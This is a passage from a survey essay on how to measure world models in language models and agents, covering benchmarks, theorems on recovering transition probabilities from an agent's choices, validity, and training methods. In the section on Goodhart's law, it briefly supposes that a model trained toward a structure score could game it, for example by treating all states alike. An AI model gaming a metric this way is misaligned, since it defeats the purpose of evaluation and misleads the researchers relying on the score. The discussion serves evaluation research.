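Qwen3-32B finished by far the fewest tasks but did best on the quiz. GLM-4.6 finished every task in the easiest games and far fewer in the hardest, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows about its environment.

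The scoring rules suggest another explanation. An agent that never entered the kitchen can't know that the apple is there, so the correct answer for that agent becomes "non-answerable". The question still seems to count towards the total. An agent that fails many tasks probably sees less of the game, so more of its questions will have this answer. If it is easier to recognise that an object was never seen than to remember where it was, failing tasks could raise the quiz score. Separate scores for answerable and non-answerable questions would show how much of the result this explains.

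The same rule complicates Liu, Yuan and colleagues' explanation that low scores on hidden properties come mainly from too little exploration. An agent that never tried to open a box should get credit for replying that it can't tell whether the box is locked. Too little exploration would lower its score only if it guessed instead.

They also gave the three open models memory systems that store and retrieve past events. The memory systems lowered task success in all nine combinations and quiz scores in seven of them, probably because summaries of the past leave out details.

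### Exploring before the test

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuned language models predicted the next state in some text games with about 99% accuracy. Small errors can still add up over many steps, as in Grid-Bench.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses environment-level queries, which are questions whose answers depend on all of an environment's rules rather than on one path through it. An example is whether it is possible to get from one state to another.

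The WorldTest protocol has two phases. The agent first explores an environment without goals or rewards, and can reset it at any time. When the agent decides to stop, the test creates a related environment with a goal. In symbols, (M′, R, H) = τ(M, ξ), where M is the environment explored, ξ the details of the task, M′ the test environment, R the scoring rule and H the number of steps. The agent knows τ, the type of task, but not ξ, so it can't just practise the answer. Only the agent's actions are scored, so people and models can take the same test.

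AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 grid worlds, including simple video games, simulations of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different outcomes. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Masked frames.** The agent sees a sequence of grids with some parts hidden and chooses the missing part of the last grid from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes during the test, and the agent must report the earliest step at which it changed. A late answer gets partial credit, and an early one gets none.
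- **Planning.** The agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without using resets.

Only change detection alters the rules of the world. An agent that stored just a few successful action sequences would have trouble with all three tasks, because no reward during exploration indicates which sequences will be useful.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen3 model. People scored nearly perfectly and outperformed all five models on every type of task.

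The comparison strongly favours people, however. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human baseline is the 80th percentile of their scores. If only about a quarter of them solved a planning problem, the human baseline for that problem would still be a full score. Each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose this baseline because some paid participants make little effort, but as a result we can't tell how far the models were behind a typical person.

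The records of exploration are more informative. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, which is a good way to test the effect of a single change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Models also often kept to rules they had inferred during exploration even when the test contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues accept that it would take another experiment to show that people do better because they use resets.

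More expensive models did better in 25 environments but not in the other 18. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign that more computation won't be enough. This is weak evidence because they compared five different models rather than one model with different amounts of computation. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, also requires an agent to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In interactive tests like these, a model works through a harness, the software that passes observations to it and carries out its actions. If the harness also helps the model keep track of what it has learned, the score measures the model and the harness together.

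### When success requires a world model

A shortcut could still happen to work on all of these tests. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and rules that don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The world model to be recovered is the set of transition probabilities, P_ss′(a), each the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent is a policy, a fixed function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

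A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. More complex goals require several simple goals in order, such as collecting a key, opening a door and returning to the start. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in this sequence. A goal can also have alternatives, any of which counts as success.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal ψ of depth n or less:

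P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

With δ = 0.2, for example, an agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. The theorem states that for any n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.5 needs depth 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.10. For an event with probability 0.001, however, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the requirement without having learned much about rare events.

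### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door closes after each attempt. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In its next ten attempts, the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen.

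| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

The best possible agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 7, which suggests a probability of about 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose wrongly at r = 6 or r = 7, because the worse alternative is more than half as likely as the better one. It can't choose wrongly at r = 5 or r = 8, so it must switch somewhere from 6 to 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. With more attempts, the switching point gives a more precise estimate.

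Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then extracted the agents' world models. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agents still did well on average. The agents failed some goals completely at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked, at least in this small environment.

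The guarantee requires good performance on every goal, while a benchmark usually reports an average. The taxi models completed at least 96% of ordinary routes, but this doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The models accept only a destination, not a goal such as visiting one intersection before another or choosing between two alternatives. Some also did badly when detours forced them off their usual routes. In a city with fixed streets, every transition probability is 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero, and an agent that met the regret bound even at depth 2 would reveal the street map exactly.

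### Agents with one-step goals

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents don't need a world model. Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another opens it 60% of the time. The best agent presses the first button. It would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%, so we can tell from its choice which button is better, but not how well either one works.

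More generally, they show that if an agent is optimal only for one-step goals, no procedure can narrow down the transition probabilities from its policy. The theorem therefore gives no reason to infer a world model from even perfect one-step success. Making legal next moves in Connect-4 is similarly weak evidence that a player is tracking the board.

### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to agents that always choose the same action in the same situation and can see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

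If an agent chooses at random, its δ must be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives in the door example would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. With δ below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the two differ enough, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

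The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look the same to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first action, it can move at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs knowledge only to choose an alternative at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

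Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "the door opens exactly five times in ten attempts" consists of 252 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. The new proof needs only two alternatives at a time, such as three successes in a row or one failure. If an optimal agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, the door must open with a probability between about 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, the error with these simpler goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

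### What the agent "contains"

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone can recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses such a model to plan, or knows its environment in a deeper sense. A lookup table like Block's would also contain a world model in this sense if it had a good action for every history and goal.

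Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activations determine its policy, so they must encode the world model too. But a probe may not be able to find it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a simple function that reads the state from the activations, whereas the extraction procedure compares the agent's choices across many different goals. An agent could therefore have a world model by the theorem's definition but not by the internal one.

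Conversely, an agent with an accurate world model might plan so badly that it fails to meet the regret bound, and the procedure might then miss a world model that a probe would find. The random-walk taxi model seems to be an example, since its map is accurate but it fails on long routes.

Success at new goals also doesn't guarantee success in a changed environment. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on both a lamp and a buzzer. An agent can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer, but it will need to know if someone removes the lamp. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned the causes as well. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

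## What a measure of world-model quality has to capture

Each failure in these experiments points to something that a measure of world-model quality has to detect. There are seven requirements:

1. The model should treat histories alike when they lead to the same state. GPT-4 solved every complete seating puzzle, but its verdicts often differed between two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.
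2. It should separate histories that lead to different states. The random Connect-4 player separates none. In Manhattan, Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal next moves and found only 104 groups, so a model that knew the group but not the intersection could still pass every next-token test.
3. It should get the transitions right, meaning how each move or event changes the state. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually give the state of a small simulated world after one event, but rarely after 64.
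4. It should know which state it is in. The random-walk taxi model has an accurate map but loses its place on long rides.
5. It should use the state in its output. BERT probably represented the difference between subjects and objects, but mostly ignored it when judging what a sentence implied.
6. It should keep working in unfamiliar conditions. A 1% chance of a detour at each move was enough to spoil a third of the championship Othello model's games.
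7. What it has learned should carry over to new tasks. The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly but did badly when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces.

The table rates the main measures against these requirements. "Yes" means the measure tests the requirement directly. "Partly" means failing the requirement tends to lower the score, but other problems could too. The ratings are judgements based on the experiments so far.

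| Measure | Merge equal states | Separate different states | Transitions | Locate state | Use state | New conditions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token test | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Compression | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| Distinction | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| State probe | no | partly | no | yes | no | no | no |
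| Editing activations | no | partly | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
| Detour test | no | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes | no |
| Inductive bias probe | partly | partly | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| Environment-level queries | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Reading probabilities from choices | no | no | yes | no | partly | no | partly |

No measure directly tests more than two of these requirements. Only a state probe directly tests whether the model represents the current state of the task, and only editing the model's activations directly tests whether it uses that representation. Both methods require access to the activations.

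Compression, distinction, state probes, editing and the inductive bias probe need histories labeled with their true states. The next-token and detour tests need a program that implements the rules. Environment-level queries need an environment the tester controls. Reading probabilities from an agent's choices requires goals that refer to known states, and checking the result requires the true probabilities. Only the inductive bias probe normally needs fine-tuning, though researchers can put the examples in a prompt instead.

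### Baselines and ceilings

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score while ignoring the state. We can correct for this by measuring how far a model has moved from a baseline towards a ceiling:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In six-row Connect-4, a blind guess is a legal move 85.7% of the time. If a model makes legal moves 95% of the time, its score corrected for guessing is (95 − 85.7)/(100 − 85.7), or about 65%, which means it avoids 65% of the illegal moves that a blind player would make. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a blind guess is legal 99.9% of the time, so a model that makes legal moves 99.95% of the time is only about halfway from chance to perfect.

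A probe's corrected score depends on the baseline. The best Othello probes got 9.4% of squares wrong on the championship model and 1.7% on the synthetic model. Guessing at random between black, white and empty gets two-thirds of the squares wrong, which gives corrected scores of 86% and 97%. A probe of a network with random weights gets 25.4% wrong, which lowers the corrected scores to 63% and 93%. The random network is the better baseline because any improvement on it is more likely to come from training.

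This correction doesn't work for compression alone because the random Connect-4 player already scores perfectly, which leaves no gap between the baseline and the maximum score.

The ceiling isn't always 100%. For D-IB it is 50% before rescaling, and for the orbit model it is the score of the oracle that Vafa and colleagues used. If the oracle also did badly, the examples would be the cause.

### Validating the measure

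A measure can have sensible baselines and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* applied this standard to 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

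Content validity, one part of construct validity, requires a test to cover every important aspect of its subject. The review's example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. For world models, the seven requirements are a rough guide to what a test should cover, and a benchmark that covers only one of them shouldn't be presented as a measure of world-model quality in general.

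Convergent validity requires that tests of the same ability agree, but they don't always. In an example from *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), the models that rank highest on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism can fall almost to the bottom when they have to complete texts on the same subject. We shouldn't expect every measure of world models to agree, though, because they can measure different things. The shortest-path taxi model scored 0.91 on a state probe, which measures what the activations contain, and 0.20 on distinction recall, which measures what the model does.

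A score has predictive validity if it predicts a separate outcome, such as performance on a new task. We can test many models to see whether the score and the outcome correlate, but larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the two could correlate only because both depend on size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in an existing statistical method that extracts general abilities from benchmark results. The main ability it extracted appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as one cause of ability and ability as one cause of scores, and allows for measurement error in the scores. It predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a method that ignores measurement error. Someone validating a structure score could use a statistical model like this, or simply compare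 language models of the same size and training budget.

Comparing models fairly also requires tests of equal difficulty. The compression test doesn't guarantee this, because each model generates its own continuations. Suppose two models each fail at random once per 1,400 tokens, but one's continuations average 20 tokens and the other's average 85. All of the continuations in a set of thirty will pass about 65% of the time for the first model and about 16% for the second. The second would look much worse even though it is just as reliable per token. Random-walk models take far longer routes than shortest-path models, so the gap between their compression scores, 0.50 against 0.10, may understate the difference between them. A failure rate per token would be easier to compare.

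### Training models towards better scores

Researchers have tried to improve these scores by changing how they train models. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the Manhattan random walks for six passes over the data, comparing next-latent prediction with three other training goals. Next-latent prediction is their extra goal of having the model predict its next internal summary. For the detour test, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time. Effective dimensions are roughly the number of dimensions that the model's final activations use.

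| Training goal | Compression | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Next token and several later ones | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| Several tokens jointly | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| Next token and next summary | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction has the best score in every column, though it ties for best on detours. Compression doesn't predict the detour results well here, since the model that predicts several tokens jointly has half the compression score of the ordinary model but handles detours about as well. The number of dimensions fits the detour results better, but four models are too few to validate either measure. A low number of dimensions can also have a trivial explanation, since a network that produced the same activations for every input would have the lowest number.

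Teoh and colleagues didn't report distinction, so we can't tell directly whether the gain in compression reduced it. A large drop seems unlikely, because a model that confused many intersections with one another would probably take illegal turns during detours.

A second study, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), did measure both. It trained models on the shortest-path taxi routes to predict four or eight tokens ahead, then added latent semantic enhancement, which penalises the model when its forecast of a later internal summary differs from the summary it forms after reading the real intermediate tokens. A further penalty ties the forecast to the token the model is trying to predict. The detour test replaced only 1% of turns, so its results aren't comparable with those of Teoh and colleagues.

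| Training goal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Four tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 70.8% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Four tokens, enhanced | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens, enhanced | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

Compression rose with every new training goal, but all four new models had lower distinction precision than the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues write that their enhancement preserves or even improves distinction precision, but this is true only for the four-token model, and only when it is compared with plain four-token training.

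The evidence is also stronger for the loss of distinction than for the gain in compression. From the ordinary model to the enhanced eight-token model, distinction precision fell by about 3.5 standard errors, while compression rose by about 2.1. The standard errors seem to reflect only the choice of test cases, so retraining the models could change the results.

Zhong and colleagues explain the tradeoff with a network of five states and two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict only the next step learns that A leads to C. If it also has to predict two steps ahead, it learns that E comes two steps after A. Because both C and D lead to E, the two-step training strengthens not only A → C but also A → D, a step that never occurs in the data. Predicting further ahead makes the model represent histories with the same future more similarly, which helps compression but makes the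 steps that lead there harder to distinguish.

On an artificial street network with 100 nodes, the model gave illegal moves a probability of 0.2% with next-token training and 1.1% with four-token training. The enhancement reduced the latter to 0.6%.

Training data seems to matter much more than these changes. The best model trained on shortest paths reached a compression score of 0.143, while ordinary next-token training on random walks gave 0.50 in the original experiment and 0.65 after more training.

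### When the score becomes the target

When people are rewarded for raising a number, they find ways to raise it that don't serve its purpose, which economists call Goodhart's law. The same can happen when a model is trained to improve a structure score. If training penalized the model for treating equal states differently, the model could easily avoid the penalty by treating all states alike. It could also learn to give matching answers only for the pairs in its training data, much as BERT learned some of the HANS templates without learning the full rule.

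*Measuring what Matters* points out that once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the methods that improve its score. The methods gradually fit the benchmark, even if developers act in good faith and nobody trains on the test.

Neither training method directly optimises compression, which makes their gains more informative. Zhong and colleagues also report that the similarity between the model's internal summaries of two routes to the same intersection and goal rose from 0.69 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence, because the methods' penalties act on those summaries. On the artificial street network, though, the similarity between summaries of unrelated histories rose only from 0.03 to 0.06, so the model hadn't simply made all its summaries alike.

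A reasonable precaution is to train a model towards one requirement and test it on others. Detour results improved in both studies, which suggests that the models learned something useful beyond better compression. The evidence from language is weaker. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text. Average accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token training and 58.8% or 59.2% with next-latent prediction, depending on how many steps ahead the model was trained to predict. Either next-latent prediction did little to help these models learn structure, or the benchmarks were poor at detecting the improvement.

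Which part of a system researchers test also matters. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer to track how five objects change places over sequences of 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the small extra network that had learned to predict the transformer's next summary could continue alone for 36 steps with over 95% accuracy. Developers don't need that network to generate text and would normally leave it out, so the finished model could lack the transition rules that training had produced.

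### Domains without agreed states

A large language model's world model is hardest to measure in a domain such as law or medicine, where nobody can list the states. Most of the measures in the table need such a list to compare the model with, so they can't be used there. Researchers have three partial solutions.

One approach is to test several candidate structures. In a contract negotiation, for example, the state might be the latest offer from each side, or it might also include who made the last concession. We can write pairs of negotiations that end with the same offers but differ in who conceded last, and check whether the model continues both in the same way. If it does, the state with only the offers describes the model better. Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison between the full board and the set of legal next moves in Othello.

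They also point out that their method depends only on which histories share a state, not on how anyone describes that state. A negotiation expert would therefore only have to judge whether two situations are equivalent, which is easier than writing a complete theory of negotiation. The comparison shows which candidate best fits the model, but it can't show that the candidate is true of negotiations. The model may also follow some structure that nobody has proposed.

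Another approach is to extract an automaton from the model's own answers with the L* algorithm, which groups histories by the continuations that are valid after them. For the small map of three intersections, starting from A, a model with the right rules would give these answers:

| Moves so far | E next | S next | W next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | valid | invalid | invalid |
| E | invalid | invalid | valid |
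| NE | invalid | valid | invalid |
| E, N | invalid | valid | invalid |

The last two rows match, so the tester merges them and gets three states. The same rows also show a transition from E, where moving N leads to the state that NE reaches directly. The tester doesn't need the real map, and people can inspect the result.

Even a low error rate makes this procedure unreliable. If a model gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, at random, two rows of 20 verdicts that ought to match will do so only about 14% of the time, so the tester would infer many states that don't exist. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a match to about 95%, but only if the model doesn't tend to repeat its mistakes. Conversation also has no short list of possible next moves, so a tester would have to choose a small set of continuations and might miss the ones that matter.

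Consistency checks need the least knowledge, because we can know that two questions have the same answer without knowing what it is. For example, a molecule's properties don't depend on how a chemist writes it down. Vafa and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that large language models make inconsistent predictions when given different representations of the same molecule. When two predictions conflict, we can tell that at least one is wrong without measuring the molecule.

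Passing such a check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A model that gives every molecule the same value is consistent, and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about concepts that it often misapplied. Testers should therefore include pairs that experts agree are different. The test then requires some outside knowledge, though less than a full list of states would.

### Usefulness for decisions

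Some researchers think a world model should be judged mainly by whether it leads to good decisions. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* defines the value of world models this way. The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view in more detail. It concerns models that researchers present as tools for robots and other agents, and many of these models generate video.

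Yu and colleagues argue that a world model should predict what would happen if the agent took a given series of actions. This differs from predicting what usually happens, which the shortest-path taxi model could do even though it had hardly any usable map.

They draw on earlier research in reinforcement learning, which found that accurate one-step predictions often don't lead to good control. A model with limited capacity can't get everything right, so its errors should fall where they do the least harm. The principle of value equivalence makes this precise. An agent can estimate the value of taking action a in state s as

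r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching each next state s′, v is the value of that state, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Two models are equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they lead to the same estimates.

Suppose an action leads to X with probability 0.7 and to Y with probability 0.3, but a model swaps the two probabilities. If X and Y are both worth 10, the expected value of the next state is 10 either way, so the error is harmless. If Y is instead worth nothing, the true expected value is 7 and the model's is 3. A compression or distinction test might penalise a model for errors that never affect a decision, while value equivalence would ignore them.

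Studies of language models have begun to measure usefulness as well. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) assesses language models that simulate text environments on their accuracy, robustness and value to an agent. Checking actions with such a model improved GPT-4o's results on a simulated shopping site by 5.5%. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered.

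It is hard to decide which decisions a test of usefulness should count. The shortest-path taxi model makes excellent decisions on ordinary rides, where 97% of its routes are the shortest possible, but it fails when detours force it onto other streets. The test has to include such cases, and someone has to think of them in advance. As the test covers more decisions, fewer of the model's errors are harmless. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must encode the environment's transitions. For general-purpose models, then, the two standards may not differ much.

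An average over decisions can also hide errors that a planner will find. Yu and colleagues stress that planners tend to select the places where a model is too optimistic. A taxi planner searching for the shortest route on a map with a few false streets would favour the false streets that seemed to save time. Yu and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how far a model's errors mislead a planner that optimises against it.

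They accept that other uses call for other standards, and that video quality is a fair test for a model meant to generate video. The same reasoning supports structural measures for some uses. A scientist who hopes to learn an unknown law from a model needs it to have the whole law right, including the parts that don't affect any current decision. A developer who wants to repair a failing model needs to know whether it never learned the task's structure or learned it but lost track of the current state, and a record of good and bad decisions usually won't show which.
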